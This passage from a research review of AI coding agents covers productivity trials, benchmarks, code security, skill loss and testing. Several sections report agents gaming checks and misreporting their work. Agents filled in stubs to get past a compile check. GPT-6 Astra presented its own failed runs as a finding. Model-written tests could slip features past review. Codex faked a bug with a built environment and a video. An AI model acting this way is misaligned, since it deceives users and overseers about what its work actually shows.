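Wen and colleagues also provide some support for moving a lasting rule from the conversation to the project file. They tested different rules in the two places, so the rules themselves may account for part of the benefit. The harness also had an effect, with GLM-5.2 meeting 80.4% of the rules in Claude Code and 76.8% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

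Other common advice has little evidence. Tang suggests that "use X" is easier for a model to follow than "do not use Y", but did not test this. *Harness-IF* does not support it, since rules that demanded something failed 23.8% of the time and rules that forbade or capped something failed 20.8%. Tang's suggestion of step-by-step guidance for unusual designs is also untested.

Tang also recommends linters, programs that check code against fixed rules. A linter works whether or not the model follows instructions, so it should reliably catch a banned library or the wrong kind of quotation mark, but it can't judge whether a design is simple or an explanation is clear. None of these experiments measured what agents do after a linter rejects their code. They may fix the violation properly or get around the check, as Sumner's agents did when they filled in stubs to make the code compile.

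## Trials of speed and tests of the finished work

The calculation of when delegation saves time used invented numbers for a two-hour job. Real numbers are hard to get because programmers who time themselves with and without AI also choose which jobs to give to the model, and may choose the ones it does best. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random which jobs are done with AI.

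*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, were 56% faster than those without it. But the task was short and started from scratch, and the model's training data probably included many simple web servers. The result is therefore weak evidence about work on a large existing program with its own conventions.

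### Sixteen developers in their own repositories

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial on that kind of program between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

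Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. They reported their own times, including the time for any changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

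The researchers measured the effect as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval (the range of effects consistent with the data) from +2% to +39%. A job that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder jobs, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

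The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed the cut had been 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, perhaps because nobody does the same job both with and without it and compares the times. Most of the programmers' reports about delegation rely on this kind of impression, so their estimates of time saved deserve some suspicion.

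The slowdown is odd because the developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had used it only on jobs where it saved time, their average completion time could not have risen. They must often have used it where it slowed them down, which is consistent with their overestimating how much it helped. Some said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, but those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount.

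### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the recordings of 74 jobs. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

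Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, the researchers found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the models were unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers slowed down more on the jobs they knew best, which fits Karpathy's experience with nanochat. But Becker and colleagues warn that the groups they compared were too small for firm conclusions about any single cause.

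More practice with Cursor might have helped, though the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The trial covers experts working on mature code they know, with models from early 2025. None of it was vibe coding, because the developers checked the code they accepted and another programmer usually reviewed it before it went into the project. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with the models saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

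### A second trial with missing jobs

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and younger.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
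| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

(A minus sign means that jobs took less time with AI.)

For the returning developers, the estimated time for a one-hour job fell from about 71 minutes to 49. Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. The new recruits' smaller saving is a little surprising if large, mature projects partly caused the first slowdown, but the two intervals overlap too much to support a conclusion.

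Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their jobs without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

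Such gaps can make the estimate too low. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. All ten would take 20 hours by hand and 16 with AI, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two jobs on which AI helps most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR (2026) lists other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a job had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than under the other, so the work done with and without AI wasn't always equally good. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

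METR therefore thinks that the true saving was probably larger than it measured, and that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which jobs AI speeds up, but in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. If they can't tell, holding back the jobs on which they expected AI to help will not bias the result much.

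*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on jobs where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would save more time, which supports METR's argument, although the savings were much smaller than the developers had hoped. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the gap, and gave no confidence intervals, so the difference could be due to chance.

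The effect also varied between developers, and the one who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD uses that figure in a rough correction for the missing data. The correction assumes that half of all jobs and half of all developers were missing, that the missing jobs benefited by a further 7 points, and that the missing developers were like the one who gained most. It gives a saving of about 20%. The assumptions deliberately favour a large saving, so 20% isn't a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because a developer who gained far more than anyone in the sample may have refused to join.

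### Comparing two models

One way to keep people in a trial is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

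Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Both models came out in 2026, so the choice of model alone can affect speed more than METR's earlier trials suggested using AI at all did.

But this figure can't be added to the earlier ones to get the saving over working without AI, because nobody in the pilot worked without it. The task was also favourable because, like the agents' nanochat experiments, it had a measurable number to improve.

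### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

In METR's first trial, a job normally ended when the project accepted the code. Many tests of coding agents end earlier, when the code passes automatic checks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 tasks involving Rails, a popular toolkit for web applications. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

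Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests whether a project would accept code. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a benchmark written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who make that decision for their projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote the grading criteria.

Cognition contrasts the tasks in FrontierCode with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must build a faster replacement for part of a library that handles networks of points and links. The prompt lists what the replacement must handle, down to the fact that Python treats 1 and True as equal, and requires it to run at least 5,000 times as fast. FrontierCode's prompts leave more for the agent to work out. For example, a prompt may report a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough programmer would look for it and fix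 both. Maintainers also expect a change to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and include tests that would catch a real mistake.

Some of the criteria are blocking. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, these are faults that would make a maintainer stop the change outright. An attempt that fails any of them scores 0, and the others get a weighted score on the full list. A model's average is therefore

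score = share of attempts with no blocking fault × average score of those attempts

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Under the scoring formula, at least 49.1% of that model's attempts must have had no blocking fault, because no attempt can score above 100%. If the attempts without a blocking fault averaged 80%, for example, their share would be 49.1 / 0.8, or about 61%, and a maintainer would reject about 39% of the model's work rather than just over half.

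The gap between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 was also wider on the harder tasks. On version 1.1, Grok scored 47.6% and Opus 54.6%. On version 2.0, where the model solutions change 89% more lines on average, Grok scored 28.6% and Opus 45.5%. A user who judges models by short, well-described jobs may therefore not notice much difference until the jobs get bigger.

Cognition gives no score for human programmers, so it isn't clear how far the models are from an ordinary contributor. Human code also has faults. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the real project accepted, often because reviewers found cases the project's version had missed. During the audit, an agent found a security hole in one accepted change.

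The company also sells a product in this market. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside review of the previous version, gives the verdict "not enough info".

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has also tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graders used the same standards as for human employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

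Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in the October round, each meeting 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would delegate a task to a model only at a score of 100%, and Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

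Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models reached the standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra.

The complete lack of successes is partly due to Epoch's choice of tasks, since leaving out work that models can already do makes them look less capable than they are. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

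Most of Epoch's tasks were also not programming tasks. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information, even though it had many examples to follow. Work that scores 65% or 82% may still be useful, but someone has to spend time reviewing it to find what is missing.

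### Code that works and isn't secure

A new feature can work correctly and still leave the program open to attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often this happens.

The researchers started with more than 20,000 changes that had fixed security holes in open-source projects over ten years, and kept those in Python projects that had also changed the tests. For each one, they went back to the version just before the fix and deleted the faulty feature. An agent then wrote a request that described what the feature should do but didn't mention the hole. The agents being tested had to write the feature again from this request.

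Each task has two sets of tests. One checks whether the feature works, and the other checks whether the security hole is closed. The old human-written version had to pass the first set and fail the second, and the repaired version had to pass both. People checked the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution. The benchmark has 186 tasks and covers 79 kinds of weakness. The average feature is 175 lines long, in a project of 236,000 lines.

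Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. These are the results in a harness called SWE-agent:

| Model | Feature works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

One of the insecure solutions was a function that checks passwords at login in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The safe version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version skipped that work and answered at once. Someone trying out the login page would see nothing wrong, but an attacker who times the replies can learn which usernames exist, and then target those people with fake emails or stolen passwords.

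Zhao and colleagues generalize too far when they write that users who accept code once it works will let in a security hole about 80% of the time. They tested only features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely, so ordinary requests should carry less risk. Because of this selection, the original human code would score 0% for security on the benchmark, so the results can't show that agents write less secure code than people do. But passing the functional tests is, on this evidence, a very weak sign of security when a feature is easy to get wrong.

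Warning the agent about security helped only slightly. The standard prompt already contained a general reminder to think about security. When the researchers also named the exact kind of weakness to avoid, Claude solved 28 of the 186 tasks securely, up from 22. When the agent first had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 27 solutions were secure, but the number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93. It named about seven kinds of weakness per task and still often missed the relevant one. Claude attempted each task only once, so the gains of five and six secure solutions could be luck.

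All four models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the percentages are probably out of date. But security may not have improved as fast as the ability to write working code. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced twice as many working features as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of them that were insecure stayed at 65%. In the harness OpenHands, the insecure share rose from 59% to 79%. This could be partly because the newer model solved additional tasks with harder security problems. But on the tasks that all four models solved, only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over the three harnesses.

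### Failures in whole applications

SusVibes tests one feature at a time, while vibe coders usually build a whole application over many requests. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications this way with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The group ran the tests in November 2025 and published its account in January 2026. It recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns.

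| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong layout | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line instead of a grid |
| Lost track of the current state | A to-do list ends up in the wrong order after the user drags an item |
| Wrong business rules | A shop applies a discount to single items instead of the whole order |
| Mishandled data | An update to a ticket uses the identifier from a different system |
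| Failed links to other services | The agent makes up an access key, so a request for a summary fails |
| Security holes | Ordinary users get answers drawn from private administrators' code |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain the same connection set-up |
| Poor knowledge of the project | The agent writes an algorithm by hand when a library already provides it |
| Hidden errors | The screen stays on "Generating…" after the request has failed |

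Only some of these bugs are silent, although DAPLab describes vibe coding's bugs that way. Anyone who opens the calendar will notice that it isn't a grid. The discount error is harder to catch. The shop's rule was 10% off any order over $40, but the program took 10% off each item that cost more than $40. A test order with one $50 item gets the correct $5 discount. An order with a $30 item and a $20 item should also get $5 off, but it gets no discount.

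The failed summary is even harder to notice because the program showed a ready-made sentence instead, "Today was a good day…", which a user might take for a dull summary. Like the function that returned 0 when its database query failed, this code hides the fault behind a plausible value.

DAPLab considers hidden errors, wrong business rules and poor knowledge of the project its most important findings. Agents made more mistakes of the last kind as the number of files grew, which matches what Fortin found when he finally read his company's code. However, DAPLab gives no error rates and built no comparable applications by hand. Its findings are useful as a list of problems to check for, but they don't show how likely each problem is, especially with newer models.

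### How the results fit together

An experiment by METR partly explains how models could do well on coding benchmarks in early 2025 and still slow down experienced programmers. METR had agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on jobs from some of the repositories used in the trial. The agents often got the core of a job right but left out documentation, important tests or the project's required style. Such code would pass tests of its core function, but the developers in the trial had to spend time supplying the rest before their projects would accept it.

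The chance of success in the break-even calculation therefore depends on what the user counts as success. For the two-hour job, delegation was worthwhile if more than 25% of results were acceptable. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on the SusVibes tasks would be well above that threshold if the feature only had to work (57.0%), but well below it if the feature also had to be secure (11.8%). Working code may be enough for a packing list that one person uses at home, but a login page also has to be secure.

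Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes which jobs people take on, including some they would never have done by hand. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed, the difference in how long their tasks take, and value, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Some developers in METR's second trial said that they now chose different kinds of jobs to suit the agents.

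None of the randomised trials tested people who can't program, for whom vibe coding may matter most. METR's first two trials tested experienced open-source developers, and its pilot timed work on a single research script. A trial couldn't compare how long non-programmers take with and without AI, because they can't do the work without it. But it could have them build the same application with different tools, and have a programmer check the results for faults like the ones DAPLab found.

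## What people lose when they accept code they do not understand

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is a theory of the program rather than its text. He used "theory" to mean the knowledge that lets them explain the program, justify it and answer questions about it.

Programmers who have this theory can match each part of the program to what it deals with in the outside world, explain why it is written that way, and see where a requested change fits. In a shop's software, for example, they know that a discount applies to the whole order, why the code adds up the order before subtracting the discount, and where a new discount for regular customers belongs.

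Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The original group gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, the second group overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. In several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Ten years later, after other people had worked on the compiler without such advice, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

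Naur thought documents fall short because a good change depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could write down rules for recognising such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face. So in his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and the death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and preferred to let a new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

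By this definition, a vibe-coded program may never have been alive. Its user knows what they asked for, but nobody can say why the code is built as it is. The model retains no record of the reasons either, and has to work from the code and any notes in the project.

Naur's conclusion is stronger than his evidence, two cases he had seen or heard about. He also wrote when only people could read a program and answer questions about it. Karpathy got surprisingly good answers about nanochat by pasting all of its code into a model, so an agent may be able to recover much of a lost theory from the code. Rewriting a program from scratch also takes far less work when an agent writes the new version.

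People who accept code without understanding it can lose in three ways. Repairs and changes take longer because someone must first figure out how the program works. Faults stay in the code because nobody knew enough to look for them. The programmer also misses the skill they would have gained by writing the code. These losses don't always occur together. For example, an expert who delegates routine code may lose no skill but still miss a fault.

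### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, contrasts this with "cognitive debt", a term she said was already becoming more common. Developers have cognitive debt when they do not know what the code they are responsible for is supposed to do, how it does it or how to change it, even if the code is easy to understand.

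Comprehension debt means nearly the same thing. *The real problem with AI coding* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2025) credits the term to Jason Gorman. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. A vibe-coded program consists almost entirely of code that no one understands.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) adds a third kind of debt to technical and cognitive debt. Intent debt builds up when nobody records what a system is for. The paper argues that each kind makes the others worse. Without a record of the purpose, new team members misunderstand the program and make poor changes, which make the code harder for the next person to understand.

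Storey saw something like this in a course where students built software products. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Fortin spent two weeks struggling with one error in code he had never reviewed, which sounds similar. But Storey doesn't say how much of the students' code AI had written, so her case supports Naur's argument better than it supports a warning about AI.

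Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release, that teams should record why they made it, and that they should meet regularly to rebuild their shared picture. These steps take up some of the time that delegation saves. In a follow-up, Storey (2026) added that AI could also make this kind of thinking more visible if teams used it deliberately. In *Cognitive debt*, Storey reports that practitioners confirmed the problem was significant for them, though people who recognise a problem are also the most likely to write in about it. She says that how to measure the debt is still an open question.

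People who don't understand their code may also repair the wrong thing. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu looks at programs that play the board game Azul, several of them built with agents. One made a move worse than any beginner's. Its author told Claude to make a series of fixes, which stopped that move but not the underlying fault. The fault kept producing other bad moves, and the author had lost the clearest sign of it.

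Luu's own program had a similar habit of opening in the second column. He had it practise on games with the columns swapped, and its play improved generally. Lowering the value it gave to that column would only have hidden the habit.

Luu had no background in machine learning and knew nothing about game-playing programs when he started. With about 20 hours of his own time, he got one that the Azul world champion thought was the stronger player. So he needed to understand how the program behaved, but not every line of its code. He learned how it behaved by plotting many measurements and asking what could have caused what he saw.

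### Learning a library with and without AI

The best evidence on lost skill comes from a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026). Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two small tasks that required Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. One task was to print a timer every second while other functions ran. All of the programmers used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio.

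Half of the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone could use web search and was told to work as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The reported "17% lower" is therefore a gap in percentage points. The figures don't quite agree, because the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. To compare the gap with the ordinary variation between participants, the researchers divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread:

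d = 4.15 / standard deviation = 0.738

The standard deviation was therefore about 5.6 points, and the gap was roughly three-quarters of it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 100 such trials (p = 0.010). The AI group finished in about 23 minutes instead of 25, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

The scores differed most on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors. Losing this skill matters because users need it when the model can't repair its own code. Participants without AI encountered a median of three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from Trio itself, such as a warning that the program had prepared a piece of work but never run it. Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors taught people how the library works. This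 explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't vary the number of errors.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Experienced programmers are still beginners in a new library, so the loss affects them too.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

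| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
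| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The researchers randomly assigned people to have AI or not, but the participants chose how to use it, so follow-up questions may not explain the difference between scores of 39% and 86%. Those who asked them may have been more curious, or known more about this kind of programming, and might have scored well anyway. There were also only two of them. To test whether the questions help, an experiment would need to have all participants generate their code with AI, then randomly select some who must ask about it.

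*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The hints version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse in the exam. The form of the help therefore probably matters, although the experiment did not involve writing software.

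In the Trio trial, mental effort seems to have mattered more than time spent typing. Participants who retyped the model's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. Several people in the AI group said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to the details, and one reported feeling "lazy".

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave the user even less to do. Their trial didn't test this, and it measured what people knew minutes after the task, not what they could do after months of work. A low score matters only to someone who will need the skill, and a vibe coder who wants a packing-list app may have no reason to learn Trio.

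### A trial in which AI raised test scores

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Some could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while the others could not use AI. Everyone then took a test without help and came back about a week later for another test and essay.

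The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. Graders also gave the AI group's unaided second essays higher marks.

The two tasks rewarded different behaviour. The programmers were supposed to finish quickly, so they could stop working once the assistant had written the answer. The students had a set time to learn a topic, and those with and without AI spent about the same time on it. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. They could let the model do part of the essay and still study what the test would cover, whereas in the Trio task, writing and fixing the code was much of the practice for the quiz.

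Of the students who used AI, 61% mainly worked with it, for example by having it explain concepts, and 9% mainly had it do the work for them. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays in the first session, but this advantage did not carry over to the essays they wrote without AI a week later. The students chose how to use AI themselves, so this comparison has the same weakness as the table of Trio users. Still, the two trials would be compatible if people learn from AI when they use it to understand something but learn little when they use it to avoid the work.

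A much longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice was one standard deviation closer to this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and could be due to chance. Yao could not see who used AI, so the link may partly reflect other differences in how people practise. Still, a small loss over years fits the Trio result better than a collapse in skill would.

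### When another developer has to change the code

Lost skill affects the person who used the model, but someone else may have to maintain the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for another developer to change. In the first stage, 39 developers with AI assistants and 37 without added a feature to a Java web application. In the second, 75 new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first stage without using AI. About 95% of participants across both stages were professionals.

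Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the code written without AI. Individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. An automatic score for code quality showed no significant difference either. The trial gives no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to change, though the results don't rule out a moderate slowdown.

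The quality of AI-written code may be less of a maintenance problem than feared, but even clear code takes longer to understand when there is more of it. One developer in the first stage let an agent do most of the work and steered it like a new colleague. The resulting code had the highest quality score of all, but it was 3,094 lines long. Four developers with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660.

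The trial could not measure the loss that Naur described, because nobody in the second stage had written the code they were changing. People who write a program by hand can usually change it faster than someone new to it can, and a vibe coder gives up that advantage. To measure this loss, researchers would have to bring the original developers back after a few months and time them changing their own code, some of it written by hand and some generated.

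Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024. The developers who used AI mostly used assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and none handed the entire job to an autonomous agent. Developers who preferred working with AI went into the AI group, so the two groups' code may differ partly because of who wrote it. Each second-stage developer made only one change, whereas Naur's compiler decayed over years of changes.

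### Does anyone have to read the code?

Simon Willison's rule was to commit only code that he could explain to somebody else. This guards against all three losses, but it takes longer the more code there is. By February 2026, Willison was looking at other ways to understand code. He quoted a programmer who asks the model to write its plan twice, as a technical version for the model and as an entertaining essay for the programmer. This inspired Willison to give the differences between two versions of his project Showboat to the image generator Nano Banana Pro. By May he valued two weeks of daily use, which shows how a program behaves but doesn't enable anyone to explain its code.

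The explanation rule protects users only if explaining code exposes its faults. It often will, since someone who has to say why a function returns 0 after a failed query may realise that it shouldn't. But a programmer could explain every line of the faulty Django login function and still not know that its timing reveals which usernames exist. If a model writes the explanation, the explanation must also be accurate, and a reader who can't follow the code is unlikely to notice when it isn't.

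In *Read Less, Steer More*, Edward Yang describes coaching junior programmers who asked him how to get better at reading code, because their agents produced so much of it. He would rather make the reading easier, so he told them to control the agent more closely. If they know how they want something to look, they should make the model do it that way, and if something makes no sense, they should make the model justify it. He compares the model to a very fast typist and points out that nobody complains about having to read code they have just written.

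His advice is less permissive than the title suggests. He calls vibe coding a trap for anyone who wants to understand the code line by line, and tells beginners to turn off automatic acceptance for a while and read every edit. People who work out a design by typing code should keep writing it themselves, at least at first.

Yang's method depends on the user knowing what the code should look like, which rules out most people who can't program. It also depends on the model following instructions. Even strong models break a good share of rules that oppose their defaults, so the user still has to check whether the model complied. The method also takes constant attention, so it would be hard to use with several agents running at once.

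Luu thinks that teams can often do without review if they test heavily enough. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small company that designed processors to compete with Intel's. By default, nobody there reviewed code, and hardly anyone wrote tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, and most of those machines generated new tests. In randomised testing, or fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks that the code's results always meet certain conditions. For a function that sorts a list, it might check that every item is at least as large as the one before and that none has disappeared.

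When a test found a bug, Centaur kept the test permanently, and the full set eventually took three months to run. According to Luu, fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. He estimates, from impression rather than measurement, that the typical software company, which relies on review, ships perhaps a thousand times as many per person. Centaur's method was expensive. The company had about 20 test engineers and as many designers, and by Luu's rough estimate it spent 55% of its effort on testing.

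A common objection is that processors are easier to test than ordinary software. Luu replies that he has since tried the method on every kind of software that someone told him it couldn't work for, and that it worked each time. A better objection is that Centaur's designers worked without code review but still understood their own designs, which is what Naur called having the theory. Centaur therefore shows that testing can replace review, but not that it can replace understanding. Luu now goes further and tests projects in which he knows neither the subject nor the code. He describes this as flying relatively blind and expects many gaps.

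Agents don't reliably fill those gaps. Everyone Luu has talked to who cares about testing thinks models write poor tests when told only something like "Write tests". Em Chu, a compiler engineer, told him the tests were "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". People who had barely tested before think the same tests are wonderful, since a little testing is much better than none. As of June 2026, fuzzers written by models usually found real bugs within minutes but missed cases that even a hasty human would have covered. They did well only when the user explained in detail how to vary and combine the inputs.

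An agent can also produce convincing evidence of something that never happened. In 2025 Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. After several impossible answers, it named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. He asked for a video, and the agent produced one showing the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something felt wrong, so he tried both versions by hand. The agent had built an artificial browser environment that faked the bug. Luu still found agents so useful that he began using them more, but he learned to make them prove their claims by running code. When he only asked for an explanation of a bug, the answer was completely wrong about half the time. Requiring the agent to test its explanation removed most of the wrong answers.

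Testing can replace reading the code only if the tests run the real program, someone knows which inputs are likely to break it, and a test can detect the fault. The faulty login page could respond correctly to a million passwords from a fuzzer and still leak information through its response times. The fuzzer would catch the leak only if someone had set it to measure those times.

Luu uses user reports to find what the tests missed, and has built a system that turns support tickets into proposed fixes, which a person at his company then reviews. By the time a ticket arrives, the fault has already reached users, and few of them complain. When he compared major incidents with the tickets they produced, a typical incident had affected about 200 users for every ticket.

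## What repositories and deployed applications show

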